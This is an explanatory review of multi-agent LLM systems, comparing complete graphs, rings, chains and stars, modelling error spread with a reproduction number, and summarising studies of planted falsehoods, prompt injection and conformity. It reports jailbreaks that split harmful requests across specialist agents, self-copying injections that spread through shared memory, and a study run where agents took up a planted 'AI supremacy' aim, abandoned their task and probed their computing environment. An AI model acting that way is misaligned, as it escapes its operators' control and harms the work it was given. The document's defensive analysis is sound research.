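# Sparse communication among AI agents as protection against spreading errors and attacks

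## What it means to limit communication between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as searching a database, running code or editing a file, and uses the results to choose its next step. Each agent has its own instructions and usually some memory. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or share files while they work on a task. Limiting communication means deciding which agents may send messages to which others and blocking all other messages.

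Firms divide work among agents because some tasks benefit from it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and computing budget for both. On financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 0.631 on average, against 0.349 for a single agent, which had to work through its sources one after another. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. When a team is worth using, its agents have to pass each other their results, and they can pass on errors in the same way. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, base their whole analysis on this trade-off, in which communication lets agents pool evidence but also gives false claims a way to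 spread.

### Six agents and their links

Suppose a firm has six agents prepare its quarterly financial report. A ledger agent pulls figures from the accounts. A filings agent reads competitors' regulatory filings, and a news agent follows the press. An analysis agent calculates ratios and forecasts, a writing agent drafts the text, and an editing agent assembles the final document.

The pattern of who can send messages to whom is the system's topology, which engineers draw as a graph with agents as points and links as lines. If every agent may write to every other, the topology is a complete graph. Each of the six agents then has five partners. Six times five is 30, but that counts every link from both ends, so the graph has 15 links. For *n* agents the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows quickly: a team of twelve would have 66. Other topologies grow only in step with the team. A chain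 passes work along a line of agents, a ring is a chain with its ends joined, and a star sends every message through one central agent, the hub. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how agents leak what they hold in memory, sets out exact definitions of all four, and for six agents they give these counts:

| Topology | Links | Links per agent (its degree) | Most steps (hops) between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
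| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Chain | 5 | 2, but 1 at each end | 5 |
| Star | 5 | 5 for the hub, 1 for the others | 2 |

A topology is dense if it has most of the possible links and sparse if it has few. Niu and colleagues tested six agents connected in a ring, a graph with 12 links, and a complete graph. Li and colleagues (2024), who were the first to cut links in agent debates, did so to save money.

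How a system behaves depends on how its links are arranged as well as how many there are. The chain and the star both have five links. In a chain that runs from the ledger agent to the editing agent, a wrong revenue figure passes through four other agents, each of which may catch it or build on it. In a star with the editing agent as hub, the figure reaches the editing agent in one hop, and the editing agent can send it to all the others in the next.

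Communication can also be limited by direction. The counts above assume that both ends of a link can send. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) allows only one-way links without loops. Six agents can still have 15 links under that rule, but no agent can send a correction back to one it hears from, either directly or through other agents.

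Agents can also communicate through shared files. If all six agents read and write the same page of notes, that page connects every pair of them, even in a system with no direct links. One of the designs compared in *Proxifield* (2026) works this way, with every agent adding updates to a common record and reading everyone else's. A wrong figure can spread through such a record almost as easily as through a complete graph. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, accordingly treat memory as a separate design choice from topology.

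### Removing links and adding a supervisor

A firm that switches its six agents from a complete graph to a star removes ten of the fifteen links between them. The switch also lets the central agent read everything, and the firm will usually ask that agent to check what it reads. Removing links and adding a checker are separate changes, and a firm can make either one without the other.

Kim and colleagues built two systems that illustrate the distinction. In the "independent" system, the agents send their answers to an aggregator, which joins them without comparing them. In the "centralized" system, an orchestrator divides up the task, follows its progress over several rounds and can stop an error before it enters the final answer. Both systems are star graphs, so any difference in errors between them must come from the supervision, including the orchestrator's feedback to its workers, and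 not from the number of links.

A system can also have supervision without sparsity. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, added an "Inspector", an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages, to existing systems. The financial team could similarly keep all 15 links and have a seventh agent read each message before delivery. The team could instead form a ring, with few links and no supervisor.

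If a star withstands errors better than a complete graph, the cause could be its fewer links, its checking hub, or both. To show that having fewer links helps, a tester has to compare a dense and a sparse graph that either both lack a checker or both have the same one. The hub also introduces a weakness that a ring does not have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building such systems, lists it as a single point of failure, because when the manager gets confused, so does everything that depends on it.

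### What can go wrong

An honest mistake starts inside an agent. For example, the filings agent misreads a figure in thousands as one in millions and passes it on. The analysis agent accepts it because it looks like the correct figures that came over the same link. How far a mistake spreads depends partly on where it starts. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) tracked invented claims through a network of agents for five rounds. Claims from central agents spread faster and further than claims from agents at the edge, which often stayed there.

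A planted falsehood is a false statement that someone deliberately puts into the system through an agent, a tool or a document. The next agent accepts it for the same reasons it would accept an honest mistake, but the attacker can choose where it enters and supply a persuasive argument for it. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) imitate this closely in *Corrupting Ties* by replacing the answers of chosen agents with fixed, biased ones and attaching a justification to each.

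A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. It comes from a user who wants something harmful done, and it doesn't have to contain anything false. In a team, the next agent may go along because it sees so little of the whole task. Hagag and colleagues describe an orchestrator that breaks a harmful request into small steps, each of which looks harmless to the specialist that carries it out.

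A self-copying instruction usually enters as a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads and then follows as if it were legitimate. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to systems that do not separate data from commands and, between agents, to messages that the recipient trusts by default. A self-copying injection also gets the recipient to pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. Sometimes the architecture copies the instruction, as when a shared memory stores incoming text word for word and serves it to the next reader. In other cases, an agent adopts an idea and argues for it to other agents.

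A timeout or an interrupted transmission can cause a message to be lost or damaged without anyone making a false statement. When a message never arrives, the next agent has nothing to accept, so the loss is usually noticeable. A damaged message is more dangerous because it can still look valid. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent responsible for verification accepted a message that was missing three required pieces of evidence. Among the failed runs with complete records, 76.2 per cent of those with partial messages showed no immediate sign of trouble. Every failure in which the evidence for the final decision never arrived did show an immediate sign.

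Removing links is unlikely to help equally against all of these problems. It takes away a path along which a mistake, a falsehood or a self-copying instruction can spread. It does little about a jailbreak that succeeds because no agent sees the whole request, and isolating the specialists further could make that worse. Extra links can help when a message is lost. If the ledger agent cannot reach the analysis agent directly, a second route through the writing agent may save the report. Robustness means how little a system's results worsen when a particular thing goes wrong, so calling a system robust means little without specifying the failure or attack.

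### What the labels in studies mean

Researchers have not agreed on names for topologies, and "flat" is probably the least consistent. Huang and colleagues define it as a complete graph with two-way links, although their sketch of it, A ↔ B ↔ C, has no link between A and C. Zhou and colleagues use the word for a chain of four agents with an extra branch that skips the verifier. Pooling the two sets of results on "flat" systems would therefore combine data from different topologies.

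"Decentralized" is nearly as loose. Kim and colleagues mean that every agent can reach every other. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, put chains under the same heading, because a chain has no central planner either. "Mesh" often means the complete graph, and *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) uses it for the densest topology it tests. Chataigner and colleagues reserve it for something thinner, in which each of five agents hears three others. (Some of those links must run one way, since five agents with three two-way links each would need seven and a half links.)

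Even "centralized", the most consistently used of these terms, can refer to different designs. *Proxifield* adds a coordinator to the existing workers, whereas *MECoBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated physical environments, makes one of the existing agents the leader. The two designs differ in team size as well as in the links between agents.

In the table, the hub counts as one of the six agents.

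| Label | Meaning in the terms used here | Links among six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Huang and colleagues: complete graph. Zhou and colleagues: chain with one extra link | 15 or 6 |
| Linear | Huang and colleagues: one-way chain | 5 |
| Sequential | Zhou and colleagues: one-way chain. Chataigner and colleagues: chain or ring | 5 or 6 |
| Centralized | Kim and colleagues: star with a supervising hub. Zhu and colleagues: star or a hierarchy with more levels | 5 |
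| Decentralized | Kim and colleagues: complete graph. Zhu and colleagues: network of direct links, or a chain | 5 to 15 |
| Independent | Kim and colleagues: star whose hub checks nothing. *Proxifield*: no links | 5 or 0 |
| Mesh | *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*: densest graph tested. Chataigner and colleagues: each agent hears three others | Up to 15, or 18 one-way links out of 30 |

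CAMEL, a system of two agents in which one refines the other's work, has been given three of these labels. Huang and colleagues class it as flat, *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives it as an example of a star, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls it a "1 to 1 mesh". None of these labels is exactly wrong, because the single link between two agents is a complete graph, a chain and a star at once. Results from CAMEL therefore provide very little evidence about density. In any study, the list of which agents can send messages to which is a safer guide than the name given to the structure.

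### The question for a firm

Whether a firm would keep limits on communication for its own benefit depends on how well they contain these failures and how much they affect the quality of ordinary work. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, the dense mesh outperformed the tree, and the tree outperformed the chain, so cutting links may make ordinary work worse. The limits also have to be real. If the six agents have separate channels but share a folder, they can still communicate through it.

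The answer also matters to people outside the firm. A group of agents can drift towards an aim that nobody gave it, for example when the aim spreads from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues make the similar point that outside attackers can reach only a few agents in an organisation, so an idea must spread inward from those agents to redirect the whole organisation. In one of their runs, agents on a shared coding project took up the cause of AI supremacy, stopped working on their task, probed the computing environment and recorded in their memory files that they belonged to a "sovereign network".

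The experimenters planted that aim and chose its wording to help it spread, so the run is not evidence that agents would adopt it unprompted. Sparse links also wouldn't stop every kind of drift, since six copies of one model might lean the same way without communicating. But when a shared aim does depend on contact, it spreads over the same links as a wrong revenue figure. Many firms would pay to keep the wrong figure out of their accounts, though few will pay to prevent the shared aim. If that motive is strong enough to keep the limits in place, everyone else gets some protection too.

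## Estimating whether an error will spread from the number of links

A firm can estimate whether an error is likely to spread through a team of agents before building the team. Niu and colleagues adapt the method from epidemiology. They calculate the reproduction number, which is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects while the error is still rare. An error tends to spread when this number is above one and to die out when it is below one. If the agents are identical, the calculation requires two facts about the agents and one about their links.

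### Four states of an agent facing a false claim

The model tracks a single checkable false claim, such as a wrong revenue figure, and places each agent in one of four states. An agent is susceptible if it has not received the claim, and exposed if it has received the claim in a message but not yet used it. It is infectious if it states the claim as true, relies on it or passes it on. It is corrected if it explicitly rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it. An observer can determine each agent's state from the message log without guessing what the agent believes.

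An exposed agent may adopt the claim and begin repeating it, or reject it and go straight to the corrected state. An infectious agent stops repeating the claim once corrected. A corrected agent that loses the evidence from its memory becomes susceptible again. Agents can also check a fact before they receive the false version, which leaves fewer of them susceptible.

If all the agents are alike, two numbers describe these transitions. The chance of adoption is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it. Advance checking lowers this probability. Exposure per link is the average number of times an infectious agent sends the claim to a given neighbour before something corrects it. Suppose the filings agent sends each neighbour an average of 0.6 messages containing a wrong figure, and a neighbour adopts the figure half the time. Each link then produces 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 adoptions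 on average.

### From links to a reproduction number

If exposure per link stays fixed, the formula is

reproduction number = chance of adoption × exposure per link × largest eigenvalue of the link matrix.

The link matrix has one row and one column for each agent, with a 1 where two agents are linked and a 0 where they aren't. Its largest eigenvalue measures how quickly the number of possible routes through the team grows with each extra hop. In a ring, a message can go two ways from each agent, including back the way it came, so the number of routes doubles with each hop and the eigenvalue is 2. In a complete graph of six agents, a message can go five ways from each agent, so the eigenvalue is 5. A chain of six agents has an eigenvalue of 1.80, slightly below the ring's, because its two end agents have only one neighbour each. In a star of six agents, a message can go five ways from the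 hub and one way from any other agent, so the number of routes grows fivefold every two hops, or by a factor of √5 (about 2.24) per hop.

The table applies the formula to the six-agent financial team, with 0.3 adoptions per link. The last two columns give the average number of agents that adopt the error directly from the agent where it starts.

| Topology | Largest eigenvalue | Reproduction number | First-step adoptions from the best-connected agent | First-step adoptions from the least-connected agent |
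|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ring | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Complete graph | 5.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the complete graph is above one. When every agent has the same number of links, the eigenvalue equals that number, so a team with 0.3 adoptions per link stays below one with up to three links per agent. The rule used later for self-copying instructions, that spread needs more than 1/*p* contacts, has the same form. The firm could also keep all 15 links and find and correct errors twice as fast, which would halve exposure per link and lower the complete graph from 1.50 to 0.75.

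The star's 0.67 is an average over two very different cases. An error in the hub reaches 1.5 other agents on average in the first step, as many as in the complete graph. An error in an outer agent has a 0.3 chance of reaching the hub, and from there it would reach an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 of the others, so it affects about 0.66 agents in all. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap in experiments that planted a false claim in two star-shaped systems, built with the agent frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI. When the claim started at the hub, the infection rate was 100 per cent in both systems. When it started at a worker, the rate was 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. It is therefore worth calculating the hub's case separately when assessing a star.

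The formula also fails for one-way pipelines. If messages only move forward, every route ends, and the largest eigenvalue is zero however likely the agents are to accept an error. Yet an error at the start of a pipeline can still reach the end. Xie and colleagues derived a similar eigenvalue condition and fitted their model to runs with five agents, in which they tracked a meaningless code word. In the one-way chain, about 92 per cent of agents had repeated the code word by the end. For a pipeline, it makes more sense to multiply the error's chances of surviving each hop. An error with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each hop has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five.

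### Enough opinions for a majority

Minimising the reproduction number alone would leave a team with no links, so Niu and colleagues add an accuracy requirement, which favours more links. Each agent forms its own opinion, receives one from each neighbour and goes with the majority, breaking ties at random. If the opinions are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, a larger group is right more often, so a target accuracy sets a minimum degree.

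Suppose each of the six agents is right 65 per cent of the time on its own. An agent in a ring has two links, so it combines three opinions and is right 72 per cent of the time. An agent with four links combines five opinions and is right 76 per cent of the time. A fifth link does not improve accuracy, because an even number of opinions can tie, and random tie-breaking cancels the benefit of the extra opinion. But at 0.3 adoptions per link, it would raise the reproduction number from 1.2 to 1.5. A firm that required 75 per cent accuracy would need at least four links per agent, so it could not keep the reproduction number below one.

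Niu and colleagues work through a larger case with 32 agents, each again right 65 per cent of the time. An agent needs 17 opinions, its own and those of 16 neighbours, to be right 90 per cent of the time. They set exposure per link at 0.12 and try three values for the chance of adoption.

| Chance of adoption | Reproduction number at degree 16 | Degrees that satisfy both requirements |
|---|---|---|
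| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31, the maximum |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

At the lowest chance of adoption, the firm can link the agents as densely as it likes. At the middle value, it can use at most 24 links per agent, which is still far from sparse. At the highest value, no topology works, because the links needed for accuracy are already enough for errors to multiply. The safe range disappears at a chance of adoption of about 0.52. Niu and colleagues also prove that, where a safe range exists, giving every agent exactly the minimum number of links produces the lowest possible reproduction number, and that a network with a few heavily connected agents has one at least as high.

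The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the boundary at one is less sharp than they suggest. In a finite team, chance can make an error die out above the boundary or spread below it. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 runs with 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents repeated the claim. When the chance of adoption was 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs at degree 16, where the reproduction number was 0.64, and in 19.6 per cent at degree 30, where it was 1.20. Outbreaks were about four times as common at the higher number, but most errors still did not cause one. A firm that cannot tolerate an outbreak from one error in twenty would need a reproduction number well below one.

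### When each sender has a fixed amount of communication

The calculations so far assume that an extra link adds exposure without weakening the existing links. This is realistic when agents broadcast, since a message copied to five colleagues is no weaker than one sent to a single colleague. It is less realistic when an agent can write to only one colleague per round or has a word limit.

Suppose an infectious agent can send 1.8 messages containing the error before something corrects it. Each neighbour receives an average of 0.9 messages if there are two neighbours and 0.36 if there are five. If the chance of adoption is 1/3, the reproduction number is 1.8 × 1/3 = 0.6 in both cases. Niu and colleagues prove that the reproduction number is the same for every topology, including a star, as long as each agent can send to at least one other and all are equally likely to adopt the claim. Under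 these conditions, extra links don't affect whether a new error tends to grow.

The mathematics has a precedent in the study of disease. *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (Gómez, Arenas and colleagues, 2009) describes a family of models that differ in how many contacts an infected individual makes per unit of time. The models range from a "contact process" to a "reactive process", and how the disease spreads depends on where in that range it falls.

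The result applies only to the early threshold. In the simulations with a fixed budget and a reproduction number of 1.2, the chance of an outbreak still ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent depending on the degree. This is probably partly because an agent with few neighbours wastes messages by sending them to the same neighbour repeatedly. An agent that sends all 1.8 messages to a single neighbour can affect only that neighbour.

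The result means that a firm could get some of the benefit of cutting links by capping how much each agent may send. It also offers a way to check published claims that sparse teams are safer. If the dense team in a comparison sent more messages in total, the difference in safety might come from message volume, and a message cap might have made the dense team just as safe.

### A test with six agents

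Niu and colleagues also checked the mechanism with a real language model. Six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 answered 36 questions about invented facts, each with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source that pointed to the right answer and was labelled with a reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers planted the wrong answer in one agent. Its neighbours then received that answer as a report labelled 0.80 reliable, and any agent that adopted it passed it on in the next round. The researchers ran each question on a ring, on a graph with four links per agent and on a complete graph.

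In the first step, an average of 0.667 neighbours adopted the wrong answer at degree 2, 1.333 at degree 4 and 1.667 at degree 5. One third of the exposed neighbours adopted it at each degree, so the increase came entirely from exposing more neighbours. For 12 of the questions, the experimenters let the error spread until it stopped. It reached 20 per cent of the other five agents on the ring and 33 per cent on each of the denser graphs.

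Both patterns follow from the labels. In all 420 decisions, the model sided with the source labelled more reliable, or answered that it was unsure when the two labels were equal. Only two of the six private sources had a label below 0.80, so only two agents could adopt the wrong answer. On average, 1.667 of these two were among the five agents that did not start with the wrong answer, or one third of the five. The complete graph exposed them all to the wrong answer at once, and the degree-four graph eventually did too, after which it could spread no further. On the ring, agents with stronger sources sometimes kept it from reaching them.

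The labels therefore caused the levelling-off after degree 4, so it isn't evidence that real teams level off there. The experiment confirms that, with a fixed chance of adoption, more links mean more adoptions in the first step. It doesn't measure how readily grok-4.3 adopts errors when messages arrive without reliability scores, as they normally would in a firm.

### Whether the chance of adoption stays fixed

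The formula assumes that the chance of adoption stays the same when a firm adds links, but the fits by Xie and colleagues suggest that it falls. They estimated a chance per link of 0.92 in the one-way chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the complete graph. A firm that applied the chain's 0.92 to a complete graph of five agents, which has an eigenvalue of 4, would calculate 3.68 instead of the 1.48 that the fitted value gives.

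*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Six agents built from three models answered factual questions under attack. Without a defence, the reproduction number was 0.86 in a ring and 1.13 in a complete graph. Agents in the complete graph have two and a half times as many links as those in the ring, but the reproduction number was only 1.3 times as high. A third graph, with a few heavily connected hubs, had a reproduction number of 1.21. If the chance of adoption were the same for every link, no graph could exceed the complete one, because it has the most links and Jamshidi takes a plain average over the agents. But in Jamshidi's model, the sender's position affects the chance of adoption. The ordering of the ring and the complete graph agrees with Niu and colleagues, but the formula would have exaggerated the difference.

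One explanation is that agents respond to both the number of contacts who repeat a claim and the number who do not. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, varied both numbers when asking the small model Mistral 7B whether it would share a political post. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. The proportion is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference, and neither can a fixed chance per contact. Using responses measured at each number of contacts, they could predict how posts spread among 1,000 simulated agents. Averaging over the number of contacts produced wrong predictions.

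*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and a version of Mistral 7B. An agent saw a forecast of the next day's temperature and learned how many of its ten peers had accepted it. The chance of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, changing little with few endorsements and then rising steeply. A plausible forecast needed three endorsements if the peers were experts and more than nine if they were unreliable. Agents instructed to be trusting could adopt a claim after one endorsement, while those instructed to be sceptical never did.

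With an S-shaped response, a single error is less dangerous than the formula suggests, but a repeated one is more dangerous. The arrangement of the links also matters in a way that the eigenvalue doesn't capture. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks of 30 agents with the same average degree. When an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, a claim reached 67 per cent of the agents on average, compared with 43 per cent when the links were mostly random. In tightly knit groups, several contacts can repeat the same claim to the same agent. Sparse links may therefore protect less well if a firm arranges them in clusters.

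More capable models may respond differently. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested conformed to wrong answers from other participants, but that ten participants often had no more influence than five. It is safest for a firm to measure adoption with its own model and the number of contacts per agent it plans to use. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number repeating the claim. In a team of six, where an agent can have one to five contacts, there are only 15 combinations with at least one contact repeating the claim, so the same procedure would take 3,000 queries per claim.

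The kind of question also matters. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models by telling them that several peers unanimously disagreed with their answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 71.0 per cent of questions answered from memory. A unanimous group exerts more pressure than a single message, so these figures are not the chance of an error spreading across one link. If they were, the 32-agent team would be safe at any density on multiple-choice questions and would have no safe topology on questions answered from memory.

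The same study tested ways to make models resist pressure from peers and found that instructions to favour their own answer also made them reject peers who were right. A company that uses such instructions to lower the chance of adoption therefore loses some of the benefit of the links. Niu and colleagues treat resistance to errors and learning from neighbours as separate quantities, but in practice one instruction can change both.

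### When copies of one model make the same mistakes

The reliability requirement depends on independent opinions, and copies of one model provide very few. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates and compared individual and team answers. Errors from two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the copies had erred independently, with no shared bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but left their shared error in place.

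A standard formula gives the effective number of independent opinions among *n* opinions with an average correlation *r* as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of 0.906, thirty copies are worth about 1.1 independent opinions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports a similar result on yes-or-no tasks such as checking code and verifying facts. It estimates a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated answers from one model, and taking the majority of three such answers gained almost nothing.

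Mixing models helps less than one might expect. Li and Hai put the correlation between openly available models from different families at about 0.6. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

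These correlations undo the argument for degree 16 in the 32-agent case. The 17 opinions that each agent collects would be worth about 2.3 independent ones at Kohli's correlation and 1.1 at that of Fortuna and Bertalanič. On the curve that Niu and colleagues use, that gives an accuracy of roughly 65 to 72 per cent, far short of 90. Adding links wouldn't close the gap, because at Kohli's correlation even an unlimited number of opinions is worth only about 2.6 independent ones. No degree would then be safe, whatever the chance of adoption. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that correlated answers could change their reliability curve.

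Sparse links protect less against errors that agents share. If all six agents would misread the same unusual table, they can all make the mistake without communicating. Errors may also spread more easily between copies of the same model. The study of Asch conformity found that models gave way most readily to wrong answers close to their own, and one copy's mistake is probably close to what the others would answer.

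Some links are still useful, because the three studies of correlation gave every member of a group the same question and material, while the agents in the financial team read different sources. A link from the ledger agent gives the analysis agent figures it can't otherwise see, which are useful even if both agents run on the same model. A link between two copies that have read the same filing adds a path for errors and very little new information.

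## Testing whether fewer links contain false statements

A firm with a working team of agents can make one agent give a wrong answer on purpose and measure how often the whole team then goes wrong, first with all the links and then with fewer. With this test, the firm does not have to rely on an estimated reproduction number.

### How to run the test

Suppose the firm wants to test its six-agent financial team. The testers collect several hundred questions with known answers, such as how much a competitor's revenue grew last year, and keep those the team answers correctly. They then rerun the team with one agent forced to give a wrong answer and record whether the final answer becomes wrong. They do this for each of the six agents, then remove a few links and repeat the test. With 500 questions, testing each graph takes 3,000 forced runs.

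A smaller test can easily miss a real difference. If one forced agent flips 20 per cent of 500 answers in one graph and 15 per cent of 500 in another, the gap is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 answers per graph, the gap would have to be about 11 percentage points to be equally convincing.

Some answers flip without any forcing, because language models vary from run to run. When Chataigner and colleagues repeated runs without planting anything, decisions hardly varied with Google's Gemma 4 models but varied substantially with two Qwen3.5 models. Testers should therefore also run each graph several times without forcing, and count only the flips beyond the rate in those runs. They should use the same questions for all graphs, keeping only those that the agents answer correctly with every graph.

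Running the procedure in reverse measures what the team loses. The testers take questions that the team answers wrongly, force one agent to be right and count how often the final answer becomes correct. Without this second half, the test would favour cutting every link, since a link that cannot carry an error cannot carry a correction either. (An agent that crashes or falls silent needs a different test, in which extra links tend to help.)

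The testers can force an error by replacing the agent's answer or instructing the agent to be wrong. They could also give it a misleading document, which is closer to what happens in practice but less reliable. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) used documents already selected for being misleading, yet the agent that read one stated the intended wrong answer at the start of only 30 to 64 per cent of discussions.

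### From a complete graph to a chain

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* reports both halves of the test. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers started with a complete graph of one-way links and removed links at random until only a chain remained. For each graph, they took 500 questions the team had answered correctly and 500 it had answered wrongly.

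A forced error had the most effect in the complete graph and the least in the chain, where the effect was up to 19 per cent lower. A forced correct answer also had the least effect in the chain, and its effect was 10.5 per cent higher in the complete graph.

These percentages describe an index and not the share of answers that flipped. To allow for the greater influence of well-connected agents, the researchers divided each agent's flips by the square root of its number of links before averaging:

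index = average over agents of (flip rate ÷ √number of links).

In a complete graph of six agents, this multiplies every flip by 1/√5, or 0.45. In a chain of six, it multiplies flips by 0.71 for the four middle agents and by 1 for the two at the ends, an average of 0.80. If the two graphs had identical flip rates, the chain's index would therefore be 80 per cent higher.

The raw effects were probably much larger than the published percentages. If the 19 per cent is a relative fall, and if flips were equally common at every position, a wrong agent made the final answer wrong less than half as often in the chain as in the complete graph, and a correct agent corrected it half as often. These estimates are rough, because an agent near the end of a chain probably has more influence than one near the start. But they suggest that the chain blocked corrections about as effectively as errors.

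Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest at moderate density, which is consistent with the range of safe degrees that Niu and colleagues derived. The advantage was small, at least in the same study's later runs with GPT-4o, where random graphs scored 84.3 per cent on MMLU, the chain 83.0 and the complete graph 82.4. Two existing methods learn which links to drop, but they balanced errors and corrections no better than random graphs of moderate density. The researchers suggest giving accurate agents many links and unreliable agents few, but a firm would need to know which agents are accurate.

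In another experiment in the same study, the researchers put an adversarial prompt into one agent, and simple sparse graphs such as the chain and the tree lost up to 11.8 per cent of their accuracy. The chain had looked robust in the other test. The two tests used different models and different measures, and either difference could explain the conflict. The chain may also have been fragile here because every message has to go through the attacked agent, and the agents after it receive nothing else.

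### Where the wrong agent sits

An older study, *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024), shows how much the position of the agent that is wrong can matter. The researchers put one attacker in a team of six GPT-4o-mini agents, where it defended a wrong answer through ten rounds of discussion. They measured the accuracy of the five honest agents on 153 factual statements, 127 common-sense questions and 113 maths problems.

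Yu and colleagues concluded that highly connected teams are more vulnerable. Their most striking result came from the "star", where accuracy on factual statements fell from 95.0 to 66.8 per cent. However, their star has ten links, whereas an ordinary star of six agents has five. This follows from the efficiency score they report for each graph, which is the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the number of hops between them. An ordinary six-agent star would score 0.667. Theirs scores 0.833, which matches a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring.

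They also report how central the attacker was in each graph. Those scores imply that the attacker was at the hub of the "star", at one end of the chain and at the root of the tree. The table adds these positions to their results.

| Graph | Links | Agents linked to the attacker | Accuracy on facts (%) | Accuracy on common sense (%) | Accuracy on maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 83.7 |
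| Tree | 5 | 2 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 78.2 | 61.4 | 83.9 |
| "Star" (hub and ring) | 10 | 5 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 84.8 |
| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | 80.4 | 58.3 | 85.8 |

The attacker could write to all five honest agents in both the "star" and the complete graph. The complete graph has five more links, all between honest agents, so each honest agent heard from four other honest agents instead of two. The complete graph did better on all three sets of questions. The ring also did better than the tree on all three sets, with one more link and the same number of agents linked to the attacker.

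The results therefore support a narrower claim than Yu and colleagues make. Links from the attacker seem to do harm, at least on tests of facts and common sense, but links among honest agents seem to help. The chain's good results may be due more to the attacker having only one neighbour than to the chain having only five links. A firm that removes links at random will remove some links among honest agents as well as some from the attacker.

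Topology also made no visible difference when the agents could easily recognise a statement as unacceptable. When an attacker defended crude stereotypes, the honest agents in all five graphs judged them correctly at least 99.6 per cent of the time after ten rounds.

Chataigner and colleagues found, by contrast, that biased answers spread less in a dense graph than in a sparse one. Five agents predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a patient would return to hospital. The researchers replaced one or more of the agents' answers with biased ones. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first agent's answer in a chain changed 25 per cent of the second agent's decisions, and replacing the second agent's answer changed 32 per cent of the third's. In the complete graph, about 12 per cent of later decisions changed even when the researchers replaced four of the five answers.

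The complete graph and the chain differed in more than their links. The final answer was decided by majority vote in the complete graph and by the last agent in the chain. Voting can't fully explain the result, because individual decisions also changed less in the complete graph. Every agent there answered before reading any other answer, while all but the first agent in the chain read another agent's answer before giving their own. The replaced agents also returned to normal in the next round, whereas the attacker in *NetSafe* never stopped attacking.

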